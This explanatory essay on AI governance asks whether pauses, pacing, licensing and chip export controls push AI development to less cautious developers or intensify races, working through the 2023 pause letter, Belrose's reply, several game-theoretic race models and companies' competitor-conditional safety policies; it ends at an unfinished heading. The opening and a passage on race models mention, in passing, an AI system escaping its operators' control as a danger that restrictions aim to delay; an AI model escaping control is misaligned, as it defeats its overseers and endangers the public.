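# Do restrictions on AI shift development to less cautious actors or intensify races?

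## The argument that AI restrictions backfire

Restrictions on artificial intelligence are measures that hold back the development of AI systems or access to them, such as pauses, slowdowns, export controls on chips, license requirements and limits on release. They appeal to people who worry about an AI catastrophe because they address many dangers at once. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, a government that wants to automate cyberattacks and an AI system that escapes its operators' control all depend on somebody having first built a sufficiently capable model. Delaying the model therefore delays all of these dangers, along with any that nobody has thought of yet. The common objection is that restrictions also create a danger, because they stop only the developers who obey them. If the others carry on, the most capable AI may end up with people who take less care with it.

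Many people who want a slowdown accept at least part of this argument. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories conceded that no company could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, but whoever holds back alone loses to the rest. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had warned that if a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up, "it could leave everyone less safe", in a passage that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduces.

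A company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence but still make the world safer. Restrictions backfire only if they leave the world as a whole in more danger, which is Anthropic's stronger claim.

### Frontier developers and compute

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. The computing power for this, called compute, comes mainly from specialized chips in large data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renting enough cloud compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. Few organizations can pay that, so a rule aimed at the frontier has to cover only a few of them directly.

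Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone who has a copy of these can make another. The United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects. Inspectors can find a data center that holds thousands of AI chips because it needs a great deal of power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they run. Very few companies can make the best ones. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia at the time had more than 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors.

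In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues raise the worry that rules limiting access to information in AI will handicap law-abiding or domestic developers while law-breakers and foreigners ignore them. This worry explains much of the interest in controlling compute, because a supplier that withholds chips denies them to careless customers as well as careful ones.

Restricting access to compute has limited effect. Running a finished model takes much less compute than training it, some dangerous specialized models need little compute at any stage, and better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. If a government cuts off developers' supply of chips, they can also smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. Sastry and colleagues expect that, over time, these developers will have stronger reasons to build their own supply chain, outside the restricting government's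 control.

### Whom each restriction binds

A pause temporarily stops training above some level of capability or compute, so it restricts the leading developers first. A developer two years behind can continue as before until it reaches that level.

Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how a government might enforce pacing. Companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their compute serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If the customers' share rose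 to 100%, the rule would become a pause. Pauses and pacing in that sense differ in degree, and when a single country adopts either, the burden falls on its own leading companies.

Under a license requirement, a developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model. The rule binds both leading developers and those behind them, but only within the regulator's jurisdiction. A company can sometimes escape the rule by moving its work or by not offering its product in the country.

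Export controls usually burden a country's rivals rather than its own developers. They forbid domestic suppliers to sell certain goods or technology abroad without government permission, so American controls on AI chips hold back Chinese developers while leaving American developers free to buy the chips. Brookings names the controls as one reason Chinese companies have less compute than their American competitors, along with weaker domestic chips and much less capital.

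Export controls can also restrict the leader if they cover the leader's own product. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline entirely for several weeks while the company complied. A restriction's effects therefore depend on whose work it stops, and its legal label is a poor guide to that.

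### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The restriction binds some developers and not others.
2. The unbound developers take up the work, catch up, or race harder.
3. The unbound developers are less cautious than the bound ones.
4. The risk this adds is greater than the risk the restriction removes.

If all four are true, the restriction raises the total risk of catastrophe.

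Premise 1 is hard to deny for any measure that one company or country takes alone. Supporters of international agreements hope to make it false. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supports a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same conditions. An agreement that broad would leave few capable developers unbound, as long as nobody cheated.

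Premise 3 concerns how developers behave. Here, a less cautious actor is one that accepts a higher chance of catastrophe for the same capability, either because its testing, safeguards or security are weaker or because it is less willing to stop when something looks wrong. It could be a foreign state laboratory or a domestic competitor. Foreign or hostile developers are not necessarily careless, since a hostile government may guard its models more closely than a friendly startup does. If the developers who gain are just as careful as the ones who stopped, the shift has little effect on the risk of accidents.

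The conclusion does not yet follow at premise 3, where people who make the argument often stop. A restriction can help less careful developers and still reduce risk overall, because some of the work it stops may never restart anywhere and the delay may itself be useful. Whether it does depends on how much more dangerous those developers are and on the leakage rate, which is the extra work done elsewhere because of the restriction divided by the work the restriction stopped. Amodei remarks in *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulations commonly worsen the problem they are meant to solve, especially when the technology is changing fast. That is a good reason to draft a rule carefully, but a general suspicion of regulation cannot settle whether a particular pause or chip control adds more risk than it removes.

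### Displacement, catch-up and race intensification

Premise 2 runs together processes that work differently and leave different evidence behind.

Displacement occurs when stopping work in one place causes it to start in another. If a country forbids large training runs, a team there might resign, join a company abroad and train the model it had planned. The model would still exist, but under different rules and perhaps with fewer safeguards.

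When the leading developer pauses, a rival can narrow the gap without changing its plans. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and pauses for six months while the rival keeps to its existing schedule. By the end of the pause, the lead has shrunk to three months, and the world's most capable model is no more capable than when the pause began.

A restriction intensifies a race when a rival responds by deciding to spend more, move faster or take less care. A government that loses access to foreign chips, for example, might put billions into domestic chip factories that it would not otherwise have built. This effect is hard to prove. Governments and companies have been raising their spending on AI for many reasons, so an increase that follows a restriction need not be a result of it.

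The argument that restrictions backfire depends on the kind of restriction. If the leader pauses, the worry is that development will move to others and that rivals will catch up. Catch-up is nearly automatic if a rival can keep advancing without the leader's help. When the leader's government withholds chips from a rival, the leader does not slow down, so the rival does not catch up in this way. A critic of chip controls has to argue that the rival reacted by building its own chips or getting more out of the ones it had, and that this reaction eventually outweighs the immediate loss of compute. Brookings reports that Chinese companies did turn to algorithmic and engineering improvements to make up for their shortage. This shows that they reacted, but not whether they are better off than they would have been with the chips.

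A person can consistently oppose a pause and support export controls, because both positions rest on the aim of keeping a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but urges the United States to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. In a comparison of two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Someone who thinks that pauses and chip controls both backfire needs separate evidence for each.

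### The 2023 open letter and Belrose's reply

The argument took its familiar form in 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and "include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to agree on shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

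Critics of the proposed six-month pause immediately asked whether other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause concerned only the largest development efforts, that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for others to close the gap. The last argument depends on the size of the lead, and it fails for any pause longer than that lead. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave the name "surgical pause" to a pause timed to make the best use of a lead.

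In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose published the best-known statement of the opposing case, an essay titled "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". The first of Belrose's three claims is that a pause would damage research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and under a pause they would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test them on.

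Belrose's second claim is that a pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely. Chips would keep improving while training was paused, and developers would use all the improvement once the pause ended. By Belrose's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Over the six months proposed in the letter, it would grow only about 15%. Judged on hardware prices alone, the objection is therefore serious for a long pause but weak for the letter's.

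The third claim is that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. It is the relevant one here, since the other two would apply even if every developer on Earth obeyed. Belrose predicted two forms of displacement. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train their models on hardware elsewhere, and the least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs with companies based abroad, some without leaving home. Belrose also predicted that the race would intensify as governments outside the pause promoted their own AI research in the hope of leaping ahead. Their progress would then create a problem of catch-up, because it would set a deadline by which the pause had to end.

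Belrose offered these as forecasts, conceded that some were probably wrong, and supported them mainly with reasoning about incentives and a comparison to the nuclear arms race. The case for premise 3 is uneven. People who break a law to train a model, or emigrate to avoid that law, have shown that they are unwilling to follow it, so it is reasonable to expect less caution from them. But Belrose mostly assumed that whole countries outside the pause would also be less careful, which is a separate claim. Belrose also conceded that AI would keep improving somewhat more slowly in the countries that did not pause. If so, displacement would be incomplete and the pause would gain some time. Premise 4 would then depend on how dangerous the remaining work was.

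Belrose and the letter's authors were partly arguing about different policies. The institute asked for a pause that covered every key developer, which would make premise 1 false. Belrose thought governments would never agree to that, and assessed the pause they might actually adopt, in the United States and some of its allies. (Belrose opposed a truly global pause as well, for fear that the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, but that objection has nothing to do with less cautious rivals.)

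Amodei's recent essays show that the three claims can be held separately. In the first, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This is close to Belrose's first claim. Amodei now regards current models as a rich source of evidence on alignment, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Although this first objection has weakened as models have improved, the worry about authoritarian rivals has not, and it is still one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause.

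Other writers reject the reasoning about rivals altogether. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians use the fear of losing a race to remove safeguards of every kind. Abiri thinks their case depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. Against the first, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a reason not to give up safety rules for a lead that will soon disappear. It offers less support for a pause by the leader alone, since a rival that closes gaps so quickly would soon catch up.

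## Models of when a one-sided restriction raises total risk

With estimates of a few quantities, one can calculate whether a restriction adds more risk than it removes. The calculation assumes that several developers are trying to build powerful AI and that the first to succeed determines the outcome. Each developer's contribution to the total risk is the chance that it is first multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, and the total risk is the sum of these contributions.

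In a hypothetical race, a careful leader has a 0.9 chance of being first and would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if it won. Its only rival has the remaining 0.1 chance and would carry a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. A government then makes the leader slow down and test its models more thoroughly, which halves the leader's risk to 5% but gives the rival a better chance of winning. If the leader's new chance of being first is p, the total risk in percent is 5p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 15p. The restriction therefore lowers total risk only if p stays above 0.6. The total would fall to 8.75% if p were 0.75, but rise to 12.5% if p were 0.5.

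In general the break-even chance is p₀ × (b − a) / (b − a′), where p₀ is the leader's original chance of being first, a and a′ are its risk before and after the restriction, and b is the rival's risk. A more dangerous rival raises the break-even chance. If b is 40% instead of 20%, the leader has to keep its chance above 0.77. If the rival is as careful as the leader was before the restriction, the break-even chance is zero, and the restriction lowers total risk as long as the leader keeps any chance of being first. But if the leader learns nothing from going slower, a′ equals a, and any drop in its chance of being first raises total risk when the rival is more dangerous.

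So far the rival has only benefited from the leader's delay. If it also races harder and takes less care, its risk, b, rises. If b rises from 20% to 30%, the leader in the original example would need to keep its chance of winning above 0.76, instead of 0.6, for the restriction to lower total risk.

The same calculation applies to chip controls. Suppose a control raises the leader's chance of being first from 0.9 to 0.95 and changes nothing else. Total risk falls from 11% to 10.5%. If the rival responds by taking fewer precautions and its own risk rises to 30%, the total returns to 11%. The initial reduction was small because a rival with a 0.1 chance of being first contributed little to the total risk.

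### The leakage rate

Suppose a rule stops training runs that would have used 100,000 chips for a year, and foreign developers respond with extra runs that use 30,000 chips for a year. The leakage rate, the extra work divided by the work stopped, is 30%. If risk were proportional to the amount of work, the rule would reduce total risk unless the foreign work was more than 3.3 times as dangerous per chip as the work it replaced.

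But risk also depends on who finishes first, which the leakage rate leaves out. If the leader with a 0.9 chance of winning in the earlier example slows down while the rival keeps to its old schedule, no work moves and leakage is zero. Yet the leader's chance could still drop below 0.6, and total risk could rise. The rate also stays the same if a rival does the same amount of work with less testing, and it counts a training run two years behind the frontier the same as one at the frontier. A low leakage rate is good evidence against displacement, but it shows little about whether rivals are catching up or how much care they take.

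### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The sum above treats each developer's risk as fixed, but developers choose how careful to be, partly based on how close their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

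A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams do not care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is small, a team that drops all precautions can beat almost any other team.

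Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team picks the same safety level, s. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the chance of disaster rises by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety.

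Under private information, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk. Under public information, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams, and safety depends on the gap in capability between the top two.

For two teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, these formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. If enmity doubles to 1, the chances rise to 75%, 83% and 83%. The risk in the model is always lowest when teams have no information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually increases the danger in the model, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability.

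The public-information condition is the most useful one for judging restrictions, because leading developers can see roughly where they stand. To find the leader's safety level with two teams, let Δ be the leader's capability minus the rival's, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival must make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. The rival therefore lets the leader win as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

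The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so its safety level is the lead (Δ) divided by the enmity (e), capped at 1. This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues state. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level, which is 1 − Δ/e when the lead is smaller than the enmity.

### Slowdowns, chip controls and safety rules in the model

Slowing the leader shrinks its lead, Δ, and unless enmity also falls, the leader has to take more risks to stay in front. A chip control widens Δ by slowing the rival, but it may also make the rival more hostile. The control reduces risk only if Δ grows by a larger factor than enmity does. The figures below are invented to show how the model behaves.

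| Illustrative case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Leader slows down | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Chip control, slightly more enmity | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Chip control, much more enmity | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |

In both chip-control cases, the lead grows by 50%. Enmity grows by 20% in the case where controls lower total risk and by 80% in the case where they raise it. Whether real controls have raised enmity that much cannot be determined from a model and requires empirical evidence.

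A slowdown does not necessarily do harm either. If the lead is 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can give up 0.3 of its lead and remain totally safe. A slowdown might also reduce the risk by reassuring the rival. If it cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 while the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would drop from 40% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a safety rule that binds only the leader, but its effect can be calculated from their payoffs. Suppose a license requires the leader to be totally safe, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. The rival can now win at any safety level below 0.7, and it prefers to, because winning at just under 0.7 is worth more than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The unregulated team therefore builds the AI, as critics of one-sided rules predict, but the chance of disaster is 30%, down from 40% without the rule. It falls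 because the race was so close that the unrestricted leader took more risk than the rival needs to take to beat a totally safe leader. With a lead of 0.4, the rule raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The rule becomes harmful when the lead exceeds e/(1 + e), where e is enmity, which is one third here. In this model, then, a rule that causes the rival to win can still reduce the chance of disaster, provided the leader would otherwise have taken large risks.

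### Rivals who fall behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always wins when information is public, so the runner-up never causes a disaster itself. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states in which either state can cause a disaster that harms both. Each state can deploy a powerful technology immediately or wait until it has learned to reduce the dangers.

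They found that the effect of a lead depends on how hostile and capable the lagging state is. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so keeping it behind makes everyone safer. If the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A chip control that holds a hostile, capable rival slightly behind could therefore raise risk even though it widens the lead. This seriously qualifies the rule about lead and enmity, because the rivals that governments most want to hold back tend to be hostile and capable.

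Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had participants play an idealized AI race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's previous moves, and risk preferences alone did not explain the choices. A laboratory game is very different from a state AI program, which has advisers, institutions and much more to lose, but the result is consistent with the model.

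*To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper by Han and colleagues, is about when to regulate such a race. In its model, developers work toward AI supremacy in some field over a number of rounds. The more rounds there are, the further off supremacy is. Safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. The length of the race matters for a one-sided rule because a speed advantage that would decide a short race may count for less in a long one, where there is more time for something to go wrong. However, the risk in this model falls only on the developer who behaves unsafely. That is roughly true when a company's product fails, but an AI that escapes control would endanger others too, so the model is a better guide to ordinary accidents than to the catastrophes that motivate a pause.

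### When a slowdown buys time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that slows down loses part of its lead and gains nothing from the extra time. In 2026 economists began to model slowdowns directly. Two papers by the economist Li Gan model development month by month and include the safety research that a slower pace allows.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows and stops when the follower catches up. If the leader halts, the follower soon has little left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

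A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests when some of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. When u is about 3.9, 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the multiple is 2, and a six-month lead lasts twelve months. If the follower copies nothing, the multiple is 1 and the same lead lasts six months. Gan does not measure the share that comes from diffusion, but infers it from estimates of the lead and the catch-up time proposed by the AI Futures Project.

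Gan then calculated the chance of a catastrophe during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. In the deliberately alarming scenario Gan used, development at full speed in one country carries a 75% risk. If leader and follower both race, the risk to the world is 80%. If the leader pauses for twelve months and uses its research compute for safety work while the follower keeps racing, the risk falls to 29%. In this scenario even a one-sided pause is worthwhile, as long as it ends before the follower catches up.

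Other domestic rules backfire. Gan considered a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader whenever its development becomes too dangerous. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but with a racing follower, it raises the risk to the world from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use older AI models also raises the world's risk, to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, and the follower, whose safety research is weaker, then catches up. The timing of a slowdown can matter more than its strictness, and a limit that spreads the delay over the whole period does much better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into making models more capable and 25% into safety throughout, the risk is 41%.

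Gan also simulated slowing the follower. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better security around algorithms, extends it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the risk falls from 29% to 24% with the chip controls and to 18% with the better security. Most of the benefit of the simulated chip controls, 3.7 of 4.8 percentage points, comes from the longer pause, so a government that tightened export controls but let its own companies race at full speed would miss most of it. The simulated follower never reacts to the controls, so the simulations cannot show whether controls would make it race harder.

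### When rival companies slow down too

Rivals may also respond to one company's restraint by holding back themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same approach to three equally careful companies that compete for a commercial prize. When all three race, each puts half of its compute into making its models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts that share to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35%. Because the companies have equal compute, this is a leakage rate of about −60%, meaning that the rivals cancel some of their own work instead of taking on what the first company dropped. The risk still falls only to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three companies made the same cut as the first.

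Gan found that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what each company would be worth anyway, and speed up if it is small. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize three times that worth. Gan assumed exactly this value, so a slightly larger prize would make rivals slow down and a slightly smaller one would make them speed up. The result for a large cut in speed is less sensitive to this assumption, but it still comes from one calculation with illustrative inputs.

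In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. Each company can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, and safety research advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger until the more advanced company goes beyond what safety research can handle, after which the danger grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

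The outcome depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from moving faster. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. Between these two values, either can be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on how each company expects the other to behave.

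Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. If the leader slows down and the rival is willing to hold back once it has caught up, both stay safe permanently. If the rival is determined to race, slowing down creates a period of safety, but the leader loses its lead. The leader's payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately, so a selfish leader races. The difference is only about 1.5%, which suggests that a modest subsidy or a little concern for the public could change the decision. Because both companies are equally dangerous in this model, slowing down does not harm the world even when it hurts the leader.

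Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see it. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and the longer they do, the further a company that cheats can get before its rivals respond. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. They also race in every equilibrium when they think the rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop.

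Information made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other's choices, so information lets them reward restraint. More information does not always help, though. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and an agreement that would have held may collapse.

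Fudenberg and Koh's results give some support to the idea that fear of catastrophe would restrain rivals not bound by a restriction, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. In that model, the winner gains a great deal and a catastrophe strikes everyone, whoever causes it. A player who waits gives up the prize without escaping the danger, so players race however large the catastrophe would be. The results seem to differ because a leader who slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes the world safer for a while and benefits from that safety itself.

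### The assumptions that decide the answer

Most of these models have a single winner, whose success ends the race, and their results depend heavily on this assumption. Gan gets a 29% risk for a one-sided pause by assuming that once one country completes its development, the other no longer poses a danger, perhaps because the winner intervenes. If the follower instead continues to the finish, the risk is 94% with the pause and 99% without it, so the pause lowers the risk by 5 percentage points instead of 51. Being first also matters less, because a rival that finishes second can still cause a catastrophe, and the careful leader should then focus mainly on making the rival safer. If Gan gives the follower the same rate of safety learning as the leader, the risk with the pause drops from 94% to 62%.

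The models also treat the value of winning as fixed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, whatever anyone does. A real restriction can change the value of winning, for example by closing a foreign market to the leader and leaving it to a company based there. The models also fit poorly when a developer withholds a finished model, because users may switch to an open-weight substitute, which is hardly a race for a prize.

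Finally, most of the models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. "The AGI Race and Existential Risk", by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, assumes that resources spent on moving faster cannot go to safety, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. If some safety work also made AI systems more useful to customers, a careful developer would fall less far behind, and a one-sided safety rule would look better than these models suggest.

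Safer technology can also encourage developers to move faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that making the riskiest technologies safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it, because states become willing to deploy what they had been avoiding. The effect is milder in Gan's model of competing companies, where companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive, and this offsets 26% to 34% of the gain.

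The effect of a pause therefore depends on how the leader uses the time. In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause lowers the risk to 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety, but leaves it at 71% if the leader gives all its compute to customers.

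## Companies that pause or slow down alone

The argument that restrictions backfire should be strongest when one company pauses and its competitors continue. Premise 1 holds by definition, because the pause binds only that company. Its competitors also don't need new laboratories or chip factories to benefit, since they are already training very similar models.

Suppose one of several leading companies stops training new models. Its products begin to look dated, and customers who want the best model move to a competitor. With less revenue, the company can afford less compute when it starts training again. Some researchers leave to work on the newest systems elsewhere. The safety team has to study models weaker than the ones that worry people, and governments have less reason to ask the company's advice. The companies that did not stop decide how capable the best models are and how thoroughly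 to test them.

How many customers and staff a company loses depends on how long it pauses. A pause in training does not make its current model worse, so customers have little reason to leave until a competitor releases something clearly better. Researchers might stay through a one-month pause but resign after a year. If the competitors who gain the customers and staff are just as careful, the pause may achieve very little, which is a good reason not to pause but does not mean that pausing backfired.

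### Competitor clauses in company policies

Anthropic adopted this reasoning as company policy in 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need before it trained or released models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

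Even then, Anthropic reserved the option in a footnote of lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent measures, because its own models would then add little to the risk. Readers disagreed about how firm the main commitment was. A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

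Anthropic dropped the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told Time, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

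Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the commitment because of a forecast that is open to question. If a careful company stops, the fastest remaining company sets the pace, and that company may not have the weakest protections.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it saw fit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, it also promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

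If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back its model until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

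These promises fit the models in the previous section, where a developer that is far enough ahead can slow down safely. They do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people who fear a backfire. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so a promise that depends on clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models may rarely apply.

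Other companies have also made their safeguards partly conditional on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

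Each clause makes sense for a company that considers only the risk it adds. But if every company ties its safeguards to its competitors', one careless release can give all of them a reason to loosen theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but its standard still depends on what the least careful company does.

Anthropic's revision also damaged trust in such promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any laboratory's safety commitments. A company deciding whether to hold back also has little reason to rely on a competitor's promise if the competitor can withdraw it as soon as the race gets closer.

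### The race to the top

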